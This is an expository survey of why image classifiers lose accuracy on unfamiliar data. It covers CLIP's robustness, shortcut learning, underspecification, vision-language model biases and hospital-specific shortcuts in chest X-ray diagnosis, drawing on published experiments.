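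Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did consistently better on twelve other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all twelve were collections of web images. Most likely, ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other web images, but predicts it much less well on images of retinas, leaves or land seen from orbit. Unlike the drop on ObjectNet, this failure occurred in networks that had been retrained on the new task, so it concerns whether years of work on ImageNet helped on other tasks.

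### The jump with CLIP

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web with their captions. One network processes the image and another processes the text. Training pushes each image's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, a method called contrastive learning. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

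Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models of the same design:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 35.8% | 0.8% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 39.8% | 22.8% | 60.5% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9% | 53.5% | 49.4% | 77.8% |

CLIP scores 16 or 17 points lower than the standard model on ImageNet but matches or beats it on nearly every other test set, so its effective robustness is large. Its gains in plain accuracy are very uneven, though. With the transformer design, CLIP leads by 27 points on renditions and two on ObjectNet, and is slightly behind on ImageNet-A.

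Fang and colleagues considered five new features of CLIP that might be responsible: the number of training images, their make-up, the use of captions in training, the phrases used at test time, and contrastive learning. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images alone, since training on a random subset of the same images lowers a model's accuracy but keeps it on the line.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one set of models on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet, both sets were about equally accurate on unfamiliar images, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Contrastive methods applied to ImageNet's images also gave little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred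 trials with different test phrases, effective robustness sometimes rose, but only because overall accuracy had dropped. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

Changing the training images did make a difference. The researchers trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full set with captions, and the two had similar effective robustness. Captions had helped mainly by making a varied collection easier to assemble, because nobody had to label the pictures by hand.

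These models were small, with less than half the accuracy of the best ImageNet classifiers, and OpenAI's own training data is private. The experiments are still good evidence that the images matter most, because in each one the researchers changed a single factor and kept the rest the same. They don't establish which property of the images helps.

### A different baseline

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object that the usual calculation is unfair to ImageNet models. It treats ImageNet as familiar data for every model, but CLIP was not trained on it. A model scores lower on unfamiliar data, so the line predicts a lower score for it under shift, and its actual score looks impressive by comparison.

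One experiment compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on the Flickr collection, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was used to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the prediction used accuracy on held-out Flickr pictures.

Their remedy is to predict from both scores at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out images from the other training source, the prediction is

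logit β(x, y) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) stretches the percentage scale much as Φ⁻¹ does, and w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the formula to many models. The line becomes a plane. For models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness over four shifted sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. The fit also improved greatly. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variation among 107 models, and the two scores together for 98%.

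The plane also worked fairly well for larger LAION models that were not used to fit it. Their average gain shrank from 22.6 points to 1.3, although a gain of 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

CLIP's 77.8% on renditions still stands, but Shi and colleagues show that it is about what one would expect from a model that does well on LAION's images. LAION includes many drawings, though, so a model's score on held-out LAION images probably already reflects some skill with them. Controlling for that score would then remove part of the advantage being studied. The method also requires a sample of each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to models whose developers keep their data private.

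### Robustness or wider coverage?

Training on broader data might teach a model to handle images unlike any it has seen, or it might just mean that fewer images are unfamiliar to it. In the simplest version of the second explanation, the training data contains the test images or near copies of them. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images have near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

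In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that near copies of test images in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar. They then retrained CLIP on the remaining pictures. For ImageNet-Sketch, they deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. For ImageNet-R, they deleted 5.7 million pictures, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

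The deletion left many other drawings in the training data, however. A model that had lost its closest matches to a sketch of a dog could still learn from sketches of cats, or from less similar sketches of dogs. A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, estimated that at least 6.4% of the remaining training pictures were renditions.

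This time they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. Keeping only the confident cases gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large collections:

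| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images held up. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. The classifiers were tuned to be right 98% of the time, so up to about a million of the "natural" images could be something else, and the true score without any renditions may be lower than 17.8%.

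The 2023 paper concluded that CLIP's performance does not come mainly from similar images in its training data. The 2024 result supports a different answer for drawings, because that experiment removed drawings as a kind of image from the training data, not just the closest examples. Mayilvahanan and colleagues go further and call the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an illusion. That is a little strong, because training on photographs does help models recognise drawings, though much less than training on drawings does. A score of 17.8% is far above chance, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

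The case for coverage is weaker for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The CLIP model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness on those sets as models trained on all of LAION, so the robustness must come from the variety of the photographs rather than from drawings. It is unclear how variety helps. LAION may contain many chairs on their sides, or a varied collection may teach a model to tell a chair from its usual surroundings. The 2023 deletion experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It barely changed accuracy on ObjectNet, but there was little to delete, because LAION's pictures were hardly more similar to ObjectNet's than ImageNet's were. Repeating the 2024 experiment would require a program that finds every unusual viewpoint among millions of photographs, and it is hard to define which viewpoints count as unusual.

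### The gaps that remain

The gap has narrowed most on drawings, mainly because the training data includes them. Wang and colleagues found no similar recovery on synthetic shifts, such as image corruptions, and deliberate attacks. On these two categories taken together, CLIP models were on average 11.8 points less accurate than standard models of the same design, though CLIP's lower starting accuracy could account for a deficit of that size. The researchers suspect that the training data lacks such altered images.

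Learning from captions also made CLIP easier to mislead with text written on an image. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category in several places on each ImageNet photograph, the standard ResNet-50 classified 68.7% correctly. CLIP's ResNet-50 classified 22.6% correctly and answered with the written name 40% of the time.

Unusual poses also remain difficult. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 others on ImageNet photographs labelled by what makes each one unusual. After accounting for overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six of ten factors, including texture, shape and small objects. They did about the same on unusual backgrounds and worse on partly visible objects and unusual poses, so their gains on drawings do not predict how well they will recognise an object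 lying on its side.

Newer networks still lose accuracy on corrupted images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six designs in *Beyond Overconfidence*, including ConvNeXt, which scores 86.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the corruptions grew stronger. This loss would matter less if a model's confidence fell with its accuracy, because people could then check the doubtful cases. The three newer designs were better than the older ones in this respect. Their confidence was too low on ordinary images, but it came closer to their actual accuracy as the images got worse.

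Engineers often correct a model's confidence by adjusting it on a set of ordinary images. For ConvNeXt, this cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet from 9.4 points to 1.6. Under heavy corruption, the same kind of correction could backfire. For EVA, another newer design, it increased the mismatch by 3.4 points at the highest corruption strength. A team that checked the correction only on familiar images would see an improvement and miss this problem.

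Confidence is also an imperfect way to identify individual mistakes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how often a classifier is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet, the figure was 85% for a standard ViT-B/16, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method also checks whether an image's internal representation is typical of the predicted category. It hardly raised the figure for that model, and raised a weaker model's from 83% to 84%. They acknowledge that it can't catch a mistake when the image's representation is typical of the wrong category.

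## What do image models rely on instead of the object itself?

A classifier can label a photograph "cow" correctly because it detects grass. Grass is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in general. Shortcuts account for part of models' drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images. They also help explain why benchmark scores don't reveal this drop in advance. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the shortcut works on both.

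### Why training favours any feature that predicts the label

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, searches for the classifier h with the smallest average penalty on the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. The formula doesn't specify which part of the image the classifier should use, so the classifier can use any feature that lowers the average.

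Suppose a team wants to tell cows from camels, and both are equally common. In the photographs the team collects, the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) indicates the right animal 95% of the time. In deployment it does so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The animal's shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time in both settings, and the errors occur because some animals are blurred or half hidden. Assume that errors from the two features are independent.

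| | Accuracy on collected images | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the background | 95% | 50% |
| Model that follows the animal | 90% | 90% |

Combining the features doesn't help. They give different answers on 14% of the collected images (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), and in those cases the background is right 68% of the time. The most accurate rule for this collection therefore ignores the animal. Testing on held-out images from the collection would also favor this wrong rule, which would score 95%, compared with 90% for the animal. Real networks combine many features of varying strength, so they rarely ignore the object altogether, but training pushes them to rely on it less.

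According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), only some of the rules a network could learn fit the training examples, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same distribution. The remaining rules include shortcuts as well as the intended rule, and only data from a different distribution can separate them.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. The network's design matters too, because a convolutional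 network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position as a shortcut here.

Animals can also rely on a cue other than the one being tested. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, until the researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows that a commercial program labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the program's top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". To measure the problem, the paper uses images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the composition.

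Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images of 15 categories of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on images from ten of the sites, and tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and at nine new sites in the same region. It misclassified 19% of the images from familiar sites and 41% from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so differences in species probably don't explain the gap.

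Cropping each picture to a box around the animal cut the error to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The network still erred more than twice as often at new sites, which suggests that the scenery cropped out was not the whole problem. Some background remains inside the box, and the sites also differ in lighting and type of camera. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network depended on the site, but it doesn't show which features the network used.

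### Texture or shape?

A model can also rely on a property of the object itself, such as its surface texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four ImageNet-trained networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16.

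A model can evidently do well on ImageNet without using an object's outline. The same paper reports that a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70% top-5 accuracy, compared with 93% for the normal version.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the texture finding. They point out that the second object's texture also covered the background of the mixed pictures, which gave it an advantage. The textures also contained colour and fragments of outline, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

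Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into nine squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape. With 36 squares, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. A more modern training method raised the network's result on the 36-square test from 28% to 62%.

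Despite their opposite titles, the two papers agree that the older networks recognized objects largely without using their overall shape. They disagree about whether the small-scale detail that mattered was texture or pieces of outline. Burgert and colleagues have the cleaner experimental design, but they mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Removing texture might reduce accuracy more on harder pictures.

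### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

In the cow and camel example, the background predicted the collected labels better than the animal's shape did. Suppose instead that each predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. A model that uses the background and a model that uses the shape then tie on the test set, and neither the data nor the score gives any reason to prefer one. In deployment, the background model is right 50% of the time and the shape model is right 95% of the time.

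D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification for this situation, in which many models score equally on the test set but behave differently in use. To look for it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest strength.

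| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images follow a normal curve, about one copy in twenty would score below 15% or above 24%. A copy's ImageNet score barely predicted its score on corrupted images. The variation increased much less on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in odd settings. Training on more images raised BiT's accuracy on every test but did not remove the variation.

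In the retinal experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a network that detects eye damage from diabetes. The test images came from four types of camera that were in the training data and a fifth that was not. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set in how reliably they gave diseased eyes higher scores than healthy ones. Chance would not easily explain this difference in spread (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from the new camera. Relative to actual disease rates, two of the copies gave nearly identical risk estimates on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth.

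The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. Accuracy varies more in small groups by chance, so D'Amour and colleagues compared this variation with that in random groups of the same size. The variation was hard to attribute to chance only for type IV, on a six-point scale from light to dark (p = 0.03). They call the result exploratory. Even if no real difference existed, testing four skin types would produce at least one such result about 11% of the time.

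More testing on the same distribution can't resolve a tie like this, because the two models' true error rates on it are equal. In the example, they give different answers on 9.5% of the images, but each is right on half of those.

The team could tell the models apart by scoring only the images where the background doesn't match the animal. On those images, the background model gets 0% and the animal model gets 95%. But this changes the mix of test images, and someone has to suspect first that a model is relying on the background.

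### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Guessing which feature a model relies on is harder with vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. Their training data is too large and varied for anyone to list the possible shortcuts in advance. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding these shortcuts as an ongoing challenge.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading features that might explain GPT-4o's mistakes. The model wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might have caused, and human reviewers kept 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

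Yang and colleagues tested each suspected shortcut by generating ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. SpuriVerse consists of the 124 remaining cases, each with its original photograph and ten generated pictures.

All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original photographs, and the best reached 37.9%. The scores are low partly because every case began as a GPT-4o error and models tend to share errors. The generated pictures are a fairer test, especially for models that weren't used to select the cases. One such model, OpenAI's o3, answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but 50% of questions about generated pictures with the misleading feature.

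Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. After training on the generated pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs with unseen shortcuts rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. Llama 3.2 11B gained 38 points on unseen shortcuts and lost 17 on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues infer that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that they had relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions.

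*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the right answers in SpuriVerse are option B. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to favour B, which would raise their scores on SpuriVerse and lower them on ordinary questions. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because always answering B would not get a model to 78%, but some of the models' apparent skill at avoiding shortcuts may reflect a preference for B.

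General knowledge can mislead a model just as a background can. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models to count details in images of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models had answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and three quarters of their answers were the correct ones for the familiar version. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the background had prompted the familiar answer.

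Larger models are not reliably better at resisting shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 CLIP-style models, which match images to captions. One test, UrbanCars, uses images of city and country cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the combination it handles worst.

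Across the 194 models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with the UrbanCars score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The amount of training data had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the UrbanCars score. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) likewise reports that newer models can beat older ones on general benchmarks and still be more susceptible to misleading context.

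Sarridis and colleagues also find that carefully filtered training data helps. They attribute a 25-point difference between models trained on two similarly sized collections to filtering alone, but the models also differ in design, so the effect of filtering may be smaller.

### Which remedies beat ordinary training?

If a team knows the shortcut, it can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error:

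minimise max_G R_G(h)

where R_G(h) is the error of classifier h on group G. In the first version of the cow and camel example there are four groups, one for each animal on each background. The model that follows the background gets every cow on sand wrong, while the model that follows the animal is 90% accurate in all four groups, so this objective selects the second.

However, the team has to know the groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always at least one group whose omission can undermine the training. If that group is left out, either ordinary training already solves the remaining problem, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. They don't prove that every omission does harm.

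The MARLA method needs no group labels. It starts from an ordinarily trained model and gives more weight to examples where that model assigned a low probability to the right label. It then learns a small correction from the weighted examples. On two sets of hospital records, accuracy for the worst-served patient group rose from 93.3% to 94.2% and from 72.1% to 78.2%. Without group labels, two earlier reweighting methods did substantially worse than ordinary training on the first set.

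Another approach is to train for invariance, so that the classifier uses only features that predict the label equally well in every source of data. Invariant risk minimisation, a well-known method of this kind, was 89.9% accurate on the group it classified least accurately in the first set of records, 3.4 points below ordinary training. The comparison may understate what the method can do, because it works best when the sources are labelled and here it had no group information. Beery and colleagues tried a related technique on the camera traps, training the network to classify animals while making the camera sites hard to tell apart, but saw no improvement.

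More varied training data has worked better, though it can lower accuracy on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures.

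| Training pictures | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures lost 16 points on ImageNet but was more robust to almost every distortion except blur. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures, with a final round on ordinary ones, worked slightly better than ordinary training. Mixing was less successful for the vision-language models. With ordinary questions added to the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65% on unseen shortcuts and 74% on ordinary questions, still seven points below its ordinary-question score before fine-tuning.

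More training data helps little if it doesn't add variety. Using half of the camera-trap pictures from each training site instead of a quarter raised accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites from 80.6% to 83.0%, and using all of them raised it only to 83.4%. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) recommends that biologists working in a new region first run a general animal detector, then train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from that region.

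## Why did medical imaging models lose accuracy at other hospitals?

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines, how staff position patients and mark the images, and how ill their patients are. These differences are visible in the images, so a network can use signs of where an image was taken as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much this can inflate a test score.

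The team rebuilt CheXNet, the 2017 pneumonia detector, and used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three sources. They trained models on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They kept the images from Indiana University's hospital network for external validation, testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

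The table lists each model's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
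| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did clearly worse at the other training hospital. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The single-hospital models' small drops there could be chance. The model trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but on each hospital's images separately it did no better than a model trained at that hospital alone.

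### How knowing the hospital raises the score

The explanation is a difference in prevalence, the share of people examined who have the condition. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. In the combined test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH.

Consider a program that ignores the lungs and simply scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without:

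- In 0.92 × 0.80 = 73.6% of such pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. The program ranks them correctly.
- In 0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80 = 24.8% of pairs, both come from the same hospital. The program gives them equal scores, which counts as half right.
- In the remaining 1.6%, the program ranks them the wrong way round.

The program's AUC is 0.736 + 0.248/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

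Within either hospital, the jointly trained network ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs correctly. Those pairs made up a quarter of the total, so to reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked at least 97% of the pairs in the first group correctly. Recognising pneumonia can't explain that figure, because the network did much worse when both members of a pair came from the same hospital.

Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

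To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, it scored 0.849 and 0.683. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain because there were few cases there, but the rise in the score on the two original hospitals is far too large to be chance.

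Building a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

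Some of the loss between hospitals may come from differences in labeling rather than from shortcuts. The Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter criteria. A model trained on one definition will score lower under another even if it reads the X-rays well.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

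In 2020 the same problem appeared in a more extreme form. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many research groups took them from one collection and their comparison images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind to find out what the models had learned.

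The first dataset combined 408 images from an online COVID-19 collection, much of it cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older NIH X-rays. The second was meant to be a fairer test, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals and 96,270 earlier images from one hospital.

Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance, or slightly more. Taking all the images from one region did not help.

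To see what the networks relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders. Saliency maps can be hard to interpret, so the team also swapped the marker on an X-ray from a healthy source with one from a COVID-19 image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

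They also checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost just as much accuracy, as did networks tested only on cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it unlikely that milder disease among the external patients explains the drop.

These models probably affected few patients. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

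Better data collection can avoid much of the problem. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared two models trained on similar numbers of X-rays. One used COVIDx, a public collection released by the COVID-Net project. The other used X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and the same months, and all had taken a laboratory test.

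| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with a perfect score on internal data performed close to chance on external data, while the model with a mediocre internal score kept its accuracy. COVID-19 is often hard to see on an X-ray, so a score near 1 should have raised suspicion.

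Zhang and colleagues also found a way to look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. They took X-rays with no sign of disease, altered the sharpness or contrast of half of them, and trained networks to detect the alteration. Although these networks weren't trained to recognize COVID-19, they separated COVIDx's positive and negative images with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This rules out sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in those collections, but they may contain others.

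### Shortcuts that hospitals share

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube already in place, and a network may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the collapsed lung.

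If a chest tube is visible in 60% of the X-rays with pneumothorax and 2% of the others at two hospitals, a program that detects only tubes would have an AUC of 0.79 at both. It would pass the external test with no loss of accuracy but miss every patient with an untreated pneumothorax in the emergency department, where it is most needed.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not seen in training. These clues also raise the external score if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training and external hospitals, or if staff at both X-ray the sickest patients from the front because they can't stand. The researchers conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. That is plausible but less certain than the measured drop,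 because the researchers showed that the networks could use these clues but did not measure how much of the external score came from them.

Other tests change the image instead of the hospital. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues trained networks to detect five conditions in X-rays from PadChest, the large Spanish collection that DeGrave and colleagues had also used. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

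This is less damning than it sounds for some of the conditions, because an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid around the lungs can show at their borders. Cutting exactly along the lung's outline also produces a strange-looking image, and accuracy improved a good deal when the researchers kept a rectangle around the lungs instead. The pneumonia result is harder to explain in these ways, because networks trained and tested on images with that whole rectangle blacked out still reached an AUC of 0.74. A simple formula using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.60, so the networks were also using other information in the rest of the image.

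The same test can also show that a model relies on the relevant part of the image. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.44, no better than guessing, with a box around the disc blacked out, and 0.78 with only the disc visible.

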